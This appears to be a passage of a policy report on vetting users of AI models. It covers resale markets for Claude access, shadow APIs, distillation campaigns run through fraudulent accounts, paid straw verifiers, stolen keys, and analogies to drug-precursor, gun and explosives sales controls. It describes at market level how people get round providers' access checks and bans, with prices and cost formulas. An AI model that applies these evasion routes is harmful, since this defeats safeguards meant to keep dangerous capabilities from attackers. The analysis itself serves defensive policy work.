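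Amazon asks businesses the more useful question of who their users will be, but appears to do little with the answer at sign-up. The form in AWS's *PutUseCaseForModelAccess* asks businesses that want Anthropic's models for their name, website, industry, use cases and intended users. According to RunsOn, a business can specify internal users, external users or both, which distinguishes a firm whose 100 staff will use the model from one that may serve a million people. Yet Classmethod's *Bedrock で Anthropic にユースケースを送信する方法を教えてください* (2025) explains that a business usually submits the form once per account and AWS then grants access automatically. The form therefore doesn't keep anyone out at sign-up, though it may help AWS investigate a problem later.

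Platforms that offer many developers' models through one interface add another intermediary. A travel company might send its requests to such a platform, which passes them to AWS, which runs the model. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* shows how one platform can pass a code identifying the end user to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. The code stays with the request even if the platform switches to another model, so the extra intermediary need not make users harder to trace, provided the travel company supplies the code.

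### What business-only access still gains

A developer that sells only to businesses has fewer customers to review, so it can review each one more thoroughly. If a full review takes ten hours, reviewing 200 firms takes 2,000 hours, roughly one employee's working year. Reviewing ten million end users the same way would take 100 million hours.

Businesses are also easier to hold responsible than anonymous members of the public. A large company has a registered address, assets that a court can seize and a reputation to lose. It may know its users better than the developer could. A bank has already checked the identity of its account holders, and a hospital knows which of its staff are doctors. If such a business limits a product to those people, the developer can benefit from checks it did not have to carry out.

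These advantages are greatest when a business uses the model internally, offers a narrow product or admits only people it knows. They are much weaker for an open chatbot with free sign-up. A company's size can make it worth suing, but it also makes cutting the company off more disruptive. Suspending a product with a million users to stop one attacker would interrupt everyone else's work.

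## Resold accounts, borrowed identities and stolen keys

A developer checks the person who opens an account, but someone else can buy or rent that account (account resale), pay a stranger to open one, or steal it. The earlier example assumed that 1 in 1,000 approved accounts ends up with someone else in one of these ways. Developers don't publish the real rate, but researchers and journalists have described the trade in some detail, mostly as it operates in China, where Anthropic does not sell Claude.

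### From account merchant to buyer

Chinese programmers call the central business in this trade a transfer station. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, a May 2026 study by Qian, describes it as a server outside China that forwards customers' requests to a model and returns the answers. Customers pay in yuan through ordinary Chinese payment apps. Anthropic sees the station's accounts and network address, but not who typed the request.

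Some suppliers open or acquire accounts in large numbers, while others sell the phone numbers, payment cards and proofs of identity needed to open them. The station pools these accounts, spreads its customers' requests across them and replaces any that the developer bans. Smaller resellers buy access from the station in bulk and sell it in small amounts on shopping sites. The buyers include students, professors, programmers and companies that build the model into their products.

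Qian reports that hardly anyone runs the whole chain, which makes it hard to shut down. If Anthropic closes a station, the suppliers still have accounts to sell and the customers still want access, so a new station can open within hours. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, describes a similar chain but found that many operators both pool accounts and sell to the public. Banning one of those operators would do more damage to the chain.

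The size of the market is uncertain. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, published in October 2026, reported that six of about 30 tenants in one Beijing office building sold access to American models, according to one occupant. 안 (2026), in *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, a column based partly on the same report, gives an estimate of thousands to tens of thousands of sellers nationwide. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence*, notes that sellers advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram.

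Some resellers also get past business checks. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026), a second-hand summary of The Information's findings, reports that they register shell companies abroad, some in the United States, which then sign business contracts with Anthropic or AWS. If so, a provider that has a signed contract with a registered company can still end up serving the same anonymous buyers who use accounts opened with false names.

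### Why resold access costs so little

Transfer stations often charge one yuan for usage that Anthropic sells for a dollar. At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is a discount of roughly 86%. Qian found prices as low as 10% of the official rate. Lenhard tracked 49 stations, and the cheapest had a median discount of 97.8%. One package offered $3,333 worth of Anthropic usage for 425 yuan, or about two US cents per dollar of usage. (Lenhard gives the figure as 13 cents, apparently by reading yuan as dollars.)

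Sellers can charge so little because they make money in three ways, which people in the trade call "one fish, three meals". The first is the markup on access they obtained cheaply, for example through free trial credits, education discounts or other people's unused allowances. They can also divide a flat-rate subscription among many customers. If a $200 subscription allows usage that would cost $2,000 at pay-as-you-go prices, a seller who resells all of it at 15% of those prices takes in $300. Some accounts cost the seller almost nothing because someone paid for them with a stolen card, but Qian could not establish what share of accounts this is.

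Sellers also cheat their customers. They can answer with a cheaper model than the one the customer chose. Developers bill by the token, a small piece of text, and sellers can charge for more tokens than the work required.

The third source of income is the customers' conversations. Every prompt and answer passes through the station's server, where the operator can keep a copy. Records of a strong model solving real programming problems are valuable for training other models, and several Chinese developers have said that cheap access is mainly a way to collect them. Qian could not verify in May that operators were selling these records systematically. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, provides some support, reporting that the Chinese company SenseTime trained models partly on conversations with Claude that intermediaries had recorded and that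 SenseTime had bought from data vendors.

These extra earnings make it harder to judge Anthropic's checks by the price of resold access. A station that profits from its customers' data can sell access for less than it paid for the accounts, so a low price does not prove that accounts are easy to obtain.

### Whether buyers get the model they pay for

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested what "shadow APIs" deliver. They define a shadow API as a service that sells access to a model through its own credentials, serves regions the developer excludes and does not disclose how it obtains the model.

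To find these services, the team searched papers from two large AI conferences in 2024. Of 2,113 papers with public code, 92 had projects that used language models through an API, and 21 of those sent requests to at least one shadow API. The team then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, which led to more services, and repeated the search until it found no new ones. In total, it found 17 services and 187 papers that had used them. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four services had closed by the time the team published its results.

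The team tested three popular services that each claimed to offer the same eight models, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one service's version of one model). It put a fixed set of questions to each endpoint and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised. For example, one endpoint sold as GPT-5 most closely resembled a small model that anyone can download.

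Errors in the matching method probably don't explain all 11 failures. In a trial with known models, the method wrongly flagged about 3% of honest endpoints, which would mean fewer than one false flag among 24 endpoints. But the trial covered only three kinds of substitution, so the error rate could be higher in other cases. Four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered. A seller would have little reason to cheat this way, so careless routing may account for some of the failures.

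Passing the identity test did not guarantee good service either. All three services passed it for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly through each of them, compared with about 84% through the official API. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may have switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. Higher prices did not predict better accuracy, although 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

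The audit did not include Claude, and the three services it tested may not be typical of transfer stations. Still, it suggests that an attacker who buys resold access can't count on getting a strong model. This offers some accidental protection against novices, who may not notice that they were given a weaker one. A more capable attacker could try several sellers and keep the one that works best.

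### The distillation campaigns of February 2026

The largest known buyers are AI companies. Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors from doing it with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

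| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence Anthropic gives for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions | Shared payment methods and synchronised traffic; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
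| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools by agents | Request metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

Metadata here means the information that accompanies a request, not its content. Anthropic also compared network addresses across accounts, and in some cases other companies had seen the same people behaving the same way on their platforms. Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions. It detected the MiniMax campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

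The laboratories reached Claude through commercial resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could also produce. Anthropic therefore had to look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of variations on one prompt. A limit on each account's usage would not have revealed the campaigns and could have inconvenienced honest customers.

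Anthropic competes with these companies and has not published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions. The US government has since made similar accusations in a joint report by the National Security Agency, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency, which named all three companies and three others (Caixin Global, 2026). 안 reports that China's commerce ministry replied that companies everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. That is true, but it does not address the use of false accounts.

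The February bans did not end the practice. In September, Anthropic reported campaigns by seven Chinese companies, including the original three. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool, and some of the accounts in that pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic also accused MiniMax of running its own resale service through a shell company, probably to collect customers' conversations. (안, who reports this accusation too, discloses that he helps MiniMax enter the Korean market.)

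### Other people who use pooled accounts

Most buyers seem to want cheap help with ordinary work, but the September report describes some whom a developer would want to examine closely. One reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The proposed work aimed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

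Another intermediary ran a platform for dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The platform reached Claude partly through a service with zero data retention, which hid the content of the requests. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days.

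The earlier formula for malicious users of leaked accounts, A·l·q, counted one recipient per account. If each leaked account serves r people, the number becomes:

A·l·r·q

In the example, about 95 accounts leaked. If each served 12 people, 1,140 people would have access without passing the check. Even if only 1 in 100 were malicious, there would be about 11 malicious users, more than the nine or ten in the original example, which assumed 1 in 10. A market that serves mostly harmless customers can therefore admit more malicious people than a few sales to criminals would.

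The share of buyers who are malicious is unknown. In a 30-day search of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. This gives a rough idea of one group of concern, but not of buyers as a whole.

### People paid to pass the check

Resellers can also hire straw buyers, who pass an identity check in their own names and then hand the account to someone else. Better document inspection or liveness detection would not catch straw buyers, because the document is genuine and the person presenting it is its owner.

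Qian describes agents who travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people for identity checks. This part of Qian's study relies on informal conversations and desk research. The evidence is better for an earlier trade in iris scans for Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that used them to verify its users. Dealers collected scans in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for under $30.

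Two reports from November 2026 concern Claude. In one, someone wrote on the Chinese social network RedNote that they had ridden a motorcycle 1,500 kilometres from Bali to Sumatra and offered villagers cash to take the identity check for Claude. The post went viral, and the Hong Kong news site HK01 then found advertisements for Claude accounts in Indonesians' names at 350 to 2,400 yuan (about $50 to $340), depending on the subscription, as Antipov reports. The sellers did not guarantee that Anthropic would leave the accounts open.

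Nobody has independently confirmed that the deals in the viral post took place. Bhyllabus l'énigme's *Promo Saham Gratis, Jasa KYC Claude, dan Risiko Identitas Warga Desa* (2026), an Indonesian blog post, found no confirmation from Anthropic or the police. It also discusses an older story that circulated alongside the Claude posts, in which people signed up poor villagers for a share-trading app, sold the free shares that came with each account and gave the villagers rice. That story also rests on a social media post. The advertisements are stronger evidence that somebody was offering such accounts, but they don't show how many people bought one or whether the accounts belonged to Indonesians.

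In Russia, intermediaries reportedly look for citizens of Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan on building sites and pay them to verify customers' Claude accounts. Claude is available in those three countries but not in Russia. The customer pays 4,000 to 5,000 roubles (about $50 to $63 at 80 roubles to the dollar), and the intermediary shares the money with the worker. *Российский IT спасают мигранты со строек. Без них Claude не открывается* (Antipov, 2026) gives these prices but not the number of customers or the workers' share. The Russian news site Life.ru credits the story to Baza, a channel on the messaging app Telegram, so the two articles should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

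A customer who pays for this service may still lose the account. Anthropic's regional rules (covered in a later section) depend on a person's location as well as their passport. If a Tajik worker on a Moscow building site passes the identity check, that proves who the worker is but does not entitle anyone to use Claude in Moscow.

The person who took the identity check may face lasting consequences. The account is in their name, so an investigation into its misuse would begin with them. Qian also warns that dealers could reuse the images to open fraudulent bank accounts or make deepfakes. A villager who accepts a small payment may not know about these risks.

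### Stolen keys and sessions

A thief can skip the check by using an account that has already passed it. Thieves steal API keys and also session tokens, which keep a browser logged in after the user enters a password. Anyone with a copy of either can often use the account as its owner would.

Microsoft brought a civil case in the United States against a group it calls Storm-2139, and in February 2025 it named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, the group used stolen customer credentials to enter AI services, including its own, and sold access along with instructions for making harmful images, some of them sexual pictures of celebrities. The buyers used access that Microsoft had approved for other people. Some members of the group built the tools, others supplied them and others used them, a division of labour much like that of the transfer stations.

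Stolen credentials seem to be plentiful. In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, Kirk (2026) examined a collection of stolen data that appeared on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and included thousands of valid session tokens for large technology and AI companies and dozens of valid API keys. Kirk does not say how many of the tokens opened AI accounts. Kirk also works for Okta, which sells protection against this kind of theft.

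Victims of key theft often find out from their bills. One software architect received a bill for $25,000, and one organisation discovered the fraud only after its bill had reached nearly $1 million. A reseller who runs up such a bill is easy to notice, but someone who needs the model for one attack may add little to the victim's normal usage. In one case Anthropic investigated, criminals stole a company's key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

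Theft is also harder to trace than paid verification. A straw buyer has met or corresponded with someone in the trade and may be able to identify them, while the owner of a stolen key may know nothing about the thief.

### What the price of an account shows

An attacker can choose the cheapest way past a check, so the check raises the attacker's costs by roughly the price of a verified account at most.

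The available prices are low.

| What sellers offer | Quoted price | Main weakness of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen personal details, documents and a video selfie, found by Persona | $12 | The package may fail the check |
| An iris scan for Worldcoin, in Qian | Under $30 | It was for a different check |
| A migrant's verification of a Claude account in Russia, in Antipov | 4,000–5,000 roubles (about $50–63) | The report traces to a Telegram channel |
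| A Claude account in an Indonesian's name, in Antipov | 350–2,400 yuan (about $50–340) | Price varies with the subscription; advertisements only |

These are asking prices, and some sellers may take the money and deliver nothing. The Indonesian prices also appear to cover more than the identity check, because they vary with the subscription. To estimate how much the check adds, a developer would need to compare the prices of a verified account and an otherwise identical unverified one. If the verified account costs $70 and the unverified one $20, the check adds about $50.

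An account that stops working after a day is worth less than one that lasts a month, so the developer should also measure how long purchased accounts survive. If an account costs P dollars, a share w of purchased accounts works and a working account lasts d days on average, then the cost of access per day is:

P / (w·d)

Suppose a verified account costs $50, half of those for sale work, and a working account lasts ten days. A day's access then costs $10. The developer could raise that to $20 by making verification hard enough to double the price of an account, or by finding the accounts in five days instead of ten. Faster detection requires nothing more from honest applicants, and it might also raise the asking price or drive some sellers out of the market.

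The same figures apply to the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, which covers novices with less than $30,000. A novice who lost ten accounts to bans and replaced each for $50 would spend $500, and only $1,000 even if half the purchases failed. The time needed to find a seller may therefore be a bigger obstacle than the money, and the safety case would need a separate measurement of that time.

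The price of getting around a check is also a poor guide to how well the check deters misuse. A price of $50 may put off a student who wants a cheaper subscription, but it is unlikely to deter a criminal who expects to steal $50,000. A check that people can get around cheaply therefore tends to exclude those who matter least for safety. Some would-be attackers might still give up because they don't know where to buy an account, don't trust the seller or fear that the seller works for the police.

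The price of resold accounts can rise because the check has improved or because more people want accounts. When Anthropic excludes another country, for example, new buyers may push up the price even though the check hasn't changed. Developers could tell which is happening by regularly buying accounts and recording how many work and for how long. They would learn little from the prices transfer stations charge for access, which also reflect shared subscriptions and income from customers' data.

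### Whether vetted tiers face the same trade

The bulk market provides little direct evidence about vetted tiers. Anthropic found no malicious use of its Mythos models, and no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, in the cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The fraudsters used models open to the public. For most of that period, at most a few hundred organisations had access to Mythos, so there were few accounts to steal or buy.

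Resellers also depend on replacing accounts quickly and cheaply. They can do this when an account requires an email address, a payment card and perhaps a paid stranger, but not when it requires a company with a professional record and a two-week review. Red Team Access is limited to 75 users per firm, and all of them could lose it if Anthropic traced a resold account to the firm. Such a small and insecure supply would be of little use to a business that sells thousands of accounts at a discount.

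An attacker, however, may need only one account. The features that make vetted access useless for bulk resale also make it scarce, so a criminal might pay far more for it than a student pays for ordinary access. A tester at an approved firm who wouldn't risk their job for $50 might do so for $20,000. Such a sale would not appear on a shopping site, so the lack of visible advertisements would be weak evidence that none had taken place.

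The lack of detected misuse is limited evidence too, because requests from a stolen account can look much like the owner's own. The period Anthropic examined also ended before October, when it opened Mythos models to individuals through Defense Access. That tier is the closest to an ordinary account, and someone paid to go through verification with a prepared story might pass.

Anthropic draws a different lesson from its biology cases, arguing that filters can't reliably detect a researcher's intent and that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is therefore to limit them to trusted users whose institutions it has checked and whose data it keeps. Keeping data would have helped with the platform that hid its users' requests. The case for institutional checks is less clear. One researcher who used Claude from an unsupported region to study dangerous bird flu was working in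 what Anthropic called "a credible institutional context". If Anthropic had checked only that the institution was real, it would have approved this person. It could have refused them only because of their country or the research itself.

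## Straw buyers and split purchases of medicines, explosives ingredients and guns

Shops dealt with straw buyers long before AI developers did. Governments let the public buy some dual-use goods but limit how much each person may buy, or require the seller to check each buyer. People can get around a purchase limit by smurfing, which means splitting a large purchase among many buyers so that each stays under the limit. Researchers have studied smurfing most closely for pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in common cold medicines that is also the main ingredient of methamphetamine made in the United States.

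### Limits on cold medicine

In 2004 Oklahoma became the first state to make customers show photo ID for pseudoephedrine and to make pharmacists log every sale, according to *Drug Control* (2013), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO. The federal Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 extended similar rules to the whole country. A customer may buy at most 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams a month. The seller must keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, check the customer's ID and record the sale in a logbook.

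The monthly limit applies to a customer's purchases from all pharmacies combined, but a paper logbook records only one pharmacy's sales. Someone who bought 9 grams at each of ten pharmacies could collect 90 grams in a month, and no single logbook would show a total over the limit.

Many states therefore linked the logbooks through the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), a shared database that the medicine's manufacturers pay for. The pharmacist enters the customer's details, and the system checks them against purchases in every participating state. If the sale would exceed the limit, the pharmacist gets an alert to refuse it. In 2011, pharmacies in 11 states made about 15.5 million sales through NPLEx and blocked about 435,000, or 2.7% of attempts. Some of the blocked customers may have been smurfs, but others were under age or had lost count of their purchases, so the number of blocked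 sales is a poor measure of how much crime the system prevents.

A shared register can also enforce other rules. LAPPA's *Methamphetamine and Precursors* (2025), a survey of state laws, reports that Alabama's system can block sales for seven to ten years to people with drug convictions. Missouri also limits each buyer to 43.2 grams a year, six times its monthly limit, so no one can buy the monthly maximum all year.

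### Why a shared register did not stop smurfing

In the example of the ten pharmacies, a shared register would cut the amount one person could buy from 90 grams to 9. An organiser who still wanted 90 grams would need ten people instead of one. The register would make smurfing harder, but it would not block the recruits' purchases, because each one is within the limit.

Recruits were easy to find. GAO reported that they included relatives, students, homeless people and gang members. A box that cost $7 or less could be resold for $30 to $100. Boxes in the NPLEx figures averaged about 2 grams, so a recruit could buy four a month and earn the group a profit of roughly $90 to $370.

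Some groups also used false identities. In 2012, police in Tennessee found a ring of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false IDs to buy over 664 grams of pseudoephedrine in nine months. The tracking system had blocked only one of their purchases. Eight people using their own names could have bought almost as much, 648 grams, without exceeding the federal limit. The false IDs may therefore have done more to hide the buyers' identities than to increase how much they could buy.

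The number of laboratories that police found fell sharply after the first sales restrictions and then rose again. GAO's figures are for incidents, which include abandoned equipment and dump sites as well as working laboratories.

| | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Over 24,000 | About 7,000 | Over 15,000 |
| Kentucky (tracking since 2008) | 622 | 310 | 1,359 |
| Oklahoma (tracking since 2006) | 914 | 114 | 880 |
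| Tennessee (tracking since 2006) | 2,369 | 603 | 2,153 |

These three states had used electronic tracking the longest, yet incidents rose faster there than in the country as a whole. The increase was concentrated in the South and Midwest, so this comparison does not show that tracking made things worse. Officials attributed the increase to both smurfing and a new production method, which let individual users make small amounts with so little pseudoephedrine that one person could buy enough without breaking the limit.

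When NPLEx began automatically blocking excessive purchases, the people involved unexpectedly became harder for police to identify. Indiana and Tennessee had previously used systems that recorded such purchases without stopping them, and police could use those records to get search warrants. AI developers face a similar choice when they suspect an account, since closing it at once prevents further misuse but may also keep them from finding out who else is involved.

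Results were no more encouraging in the Australian state of Queensland, which introduced an electronic register called Project STOP in 2005. *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, a 2025 review of 26 evaluations by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, reports that laboratory detections declined at first but rose once 90% of pharmacies had joined. Another evaluation found no significant change in arrests for production. A register may help police find laboratories, so a rise in detections need not mean that more were operating.

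### What prescriptions changed

Oregon began requiring a prescription for pseudoephedrine in 2006, and Mississippi did the same in 2010. An organiser then needed buyers who could persuade a doctor to prescribe it, whereas before anyone with an ID card would do. Police in both states told GAO that they knew of no laboratory supplied through forged prescriptions, improper prescribing or visits to several doctors.

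In Mississippi, reported incidents fell by 66% from their peak, to about 321 in 2011. But they also fell by more than half in every neighbouring state except Tennessee. Federal money for cleaning up laboratories had run out for much of 2011, so police had less reason to report the ones they found. Two evaluations in the review by Giommoni and colleagues still credited the prescription rule with reductions of 50% and 77%.

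The evidence for Oregon is less consistent. GAO compared the state with others before and after the prescription rule, adjusting for differences such as police numbers and distance from Mexico, and estimated that the rule reduced the incident rate by more than 90%. A second method also showed a reduction but fitted Oregon's earlier figures too poorly to estimate its size. Two other studies, both from 2012, contradicted GAO's finding. One, by Cunningham and colleagues, found that the rule had no effect on laboratory seizures and suggested that Oregon already had too few for a further fall to be detectable. Incidents there had dropped by almost 63% from their 2004 peak before the rule began.

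People could also cross a state border to avoid the rule. By 2012, NPLEx had recorded more than 172,000 purchases made in neighbouring states with Mississippi IDs. Many may have been for colds, but Mississippi police believed that a substantial share went to meth laboratories. Arkansas responded by requiring a prescription from anyone without an Arkansas or active-duty military ID, and Alabama required a prescription from residents of states with a prescription rule.

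The rule also affected people who only wanted cold medicine. Recorded sales and prescriptions in Mississippi fell from about 749,000 units in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011, a drop of 74%. These figures exclude Walmart and do not show how much of the drop came from fewer purchases for laboratories, people switching to another medicine, or people shopping across the border. GAO could not estimate the overall cost to consumers because it had no data on what they paid to get a prescription.

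Both states later went back to sales without a prescription. Mississippi changed its law in 2021 and set a monthly limit of 7.2 grams, according to CHPA (2021), the trade association through which manufacturers fund NPLEx. *HB 2648 Staff Measure Summary* (Droppers, 2021) describes Oregon's new rules, which took effect in January 2022. Buyers must be adults with photo ID, and pharmacists must check each purchase in an electronic tracking system, which 37 other states already used, according to CHPA's (2021) announcement of the Oregon law.

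### Fewer small laboratories, but as much methamphetamine

A restriction can close laboratories without reducing how much methamphetamine people use. To separate the two effects, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, studied 35 states that restricted retail sales at different times between 2004 and 2006. They compared each state after its law took effect with states that had not yet acted in the same months. This mattered because the number of laboratories was already falling nationally before most of the laws took effect.

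They estimated that the restrictions reduced the number of laboratories by 36%, or about five fewer discoveries per state each month. The reduction was 32% for laboratories that could make less than two ounces at a time, 54% for those that could make two to eight ounces, and 22% for the largest, though this last figure could have been due to chance. Overall production capacity fell by about 26%, or by 17% if the uncertain results for larger laboratories count as zero.

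All these figures are based on laboratories that police discovered. If the logbooks helped police find a larger share of the laboratories that existed, the true reduction was greater than 36%.

Dobkin and colleagues found no rise in the price of methamphetamine, no fall in positive drug tests at workplaces or in hospitals, and no change in arrests for possession and sale. This is probably because buyers switched to imports, mainly from Mexico. Freylejer and Orr, in a study included in Giommoni and colleagues' review, estimated that the controls more than doubled the cost of domestic production, but that imports offset 62% to 83% of the effect on prices. Most methamphetamine in the United States now comes from Mexico, according to LAPPA.

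The laws still did some good by closing home laboratories, which cause fires, poison children and leave toxic waste. Closing them helps the people nearby even if drug users find another supplier. Similarly, a user restriction could reduce misuse of one developer's model without reducing AI-assisted crime, if criminals can switch to a similar model.

Restrictions on large suppliers had more effect on drug use, at least for a while. In 1995 the US government disrupted the supply of methamphetamine ingredients. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price of methamphetamine tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and hospital admissions linked to amphetamines halved. The price fell back to its earlier level within four months, and purity and admissions were close to their earlier levels within 18 months.

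Giommoni and colleagues found the same contrast across 37 interventions. Five of the ten aimed at wholesale trade were effective, compared with seven of the 25 aimed at retail sales. Both closures of companies that diverted chemicals were effective. The interventions differed in many other ways, so these counts do not prove that wholesale controls are always better. But a limit on boxes could hardly affect large producers, because they did not buy their ingredients one box at a time.

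Retail limits may favour larger criminal groups. The Czech Republic had many small methamphetamine producers when it tightened its rules on medicine sales in 2009. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that methamphetamine arrests and non-fatal poisonings did not fall, but that organised crime and foreign nationals became more involved. Small producers depended on local pharmacies, while organised groups could import medicine from neighbouring countries with looser rules.

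### Guns and the person at the counter

US federal law does not limit how many guns a person may buy, so a trafficker mainly needs one buyer who can pass a background check, rather than many buyers. In a straw purchase, that person buys a gun from a licensed dealer for someone else while claiming to be the actual buyer. The Supreme Court ruled in *Abramski v. United States* (2014) that the false claim is a crime even if the other person could legally have bought the gun. Buying a gun as a genuine gift is legal, and the dealer may be unable to tell a gift from a straw purchase.

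The background check can reveal reasons to refuse the customer, such as a felony conviction. It does not cover the person who will receive the gun, because the dealer does not know anyone else is involved. Unlike NPLEx, the federal system keeps no lasting record of the people it approves, so a dealer cannot learn from it that a customer bought several guns elsewhere last week.

Federal law partly fills this gap by requiring dealers to report anyone who buys two or more handguns from them within any five business days. The report can start an investigation, but it does not stop the sale.

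Guns have serial numbers, so police who recover one at a crime scene can often trace it through manufacturer and dealer records to the first retail buyer. Even if that person was a straw buyer, investigators then have someone to question. The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022 gave them more leverage over straw buyers by setting a maximum sentence of 15 years in prison for knowingly buying a gun for someone who is barred from having one or plans to commit a felony with it. The maximum rises to 25 years in the most serious cases.

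### Licences and reports for explosives ingredients

A European Union regulation that has applied since 2021 generally bars members of the public from buying the more dangerous chemicals used to make explosives above a set concentration. A member state may license a person to buy somewhat stronger versions after considering why the applicant needs the chemical, whether a safer alternative would do and whether the applicant has a criminal record. Businesses that need the chemicals do not need this licence, but the seller must check their identity, their trade and the intended use.

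Other chemicals, such as acetone, are too common for licensing to be practical. Anyone can buy them, but shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Warning signs include a customer who cannot explain the intended use, wants an unusual quantity or refuses to show identification. Sellers use their judgement instead of a fixed limit, so they can still report a buyer who splits a purchase into small amounts. The rule works less well if the buyer goes to several shops and makes one ordinary purchase at each.

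### When a limit per person works

A limit per person is most useful against someone who needs a large quantity. Someone who needs a hundred times the limit must find at least a hundred buyers. The distillation campaigns against Claude took thousands of accounts, but someone who wants help with one cyberattack may need only one account. OpenAI's limit of one verified account or organisation per person therefore makes large-scale distillation harder, but does little to stop that attacker from using a single straw buyer.

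Sharing a register worked against people who visited many shops under one name. A developer can already do the same for its own accounts by comparing all the applications it receives, but it generally cannot see whether the same person has opened accounts with its competitors (a later section covers how providers share information). Even a perfect register of names would not stop people from recruiting others to buy for them.

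The supply of suitable buyers seems to matter more. Prescription requirements made them scarcer, and the strongest results for Mississippi suggest that this helped. AI developers also narrow the pool when they ask for a professional record before granting access to a vetted tier. Ordinary identity checks don't make buyers scarce, because millions of people have passports, and a recruit for an AI account doesn't have to visit a particular shop or even be on the same continent as the person who uses the account.

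An AI account is easier to trace than a box of tablets or a gun because its requests pass through the developer's servers, whereas a gun dealer gets no record when the gun is fired. But if the account has been resold, the developer may be able to trace it only as far as a straw buyer or a reseller.

Penalties could make recruits harder to find. Alabama has made smurfing (splitting purchases to get around legal limits) a crime, even for people who buy at someone else's direction. An AI developer can close a straw buyer's account, but someone who was paid to pass the identity check loses nothing because they never wanted the account. To have that person punished, the developer would need help from police in their country, where selling a verification may not be a crime. The Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association (LAPPA) records which states punish smurfing but does not measure whether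 the penalties deter it, so it is uncertain whether a new offence for AI accounts would work.

A seller's own interests also affect how strictly it restricts sales. When Arkansas required pharmacists to decide whether each customer had a legitimate medical need for pseudoephedrine, Walmart refused to sell it there without a prescription, apparently because the revenue was not worth the risk or trouble of making those decisions. An AI developer has a similar reason to act against a reseller who divides a flat-rate subscription among many customers. It has less financial reason to act against a reseller who pays full price for every request, even though that reseller's customers may be just as dangerous.

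An AI developer that discovers a straw buyer can close the account, whereas a pharmacist who learns that a customer was a smurf cannot take back the tablets. But an account doesn't run out, so a straw buyer may have to pass an identity check only once. A smurf has to return every month, which gives the pharmacy another chance to catch them. Closing the account also cannot recover what the model has already produced, such as a working attack on a company's network.

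## Misuse by people who passed the vetting

A person can pass every check honestly and still misuse a model later. Security specialists call someone who misuses authorised access, or passes it on, an insider. Unlike a straw buyer, who applies intending to hand over the account, an insider may have had no such plan when they applied. The US armed forces have run a screening programme for people who work with nuclear weapons since the 1960s, and US laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens have screened their staff since the early 2000s. Both systems have produced far more evidence about insiders than AI developers have published.

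### What a background check can see

A background check finds things that leave a record, such as convictions, debts and dismissals, so it cannot detect a decision that the person has not yet made. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* is US government advice for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. It counts people as possible insider threats if others coerce them into giving access or if they misuse their access after a major change in their lives, and people in either situation may have clean records.

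*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects failures from nuclear sites, armies, banks and intelligence agencies. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, had been a trusted employee there for many years. In Northern Ireland in 2004, thieves held the families of two bank managers hostage and made the managers help them take £26 million. No check on the managers' past could have prevented this. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

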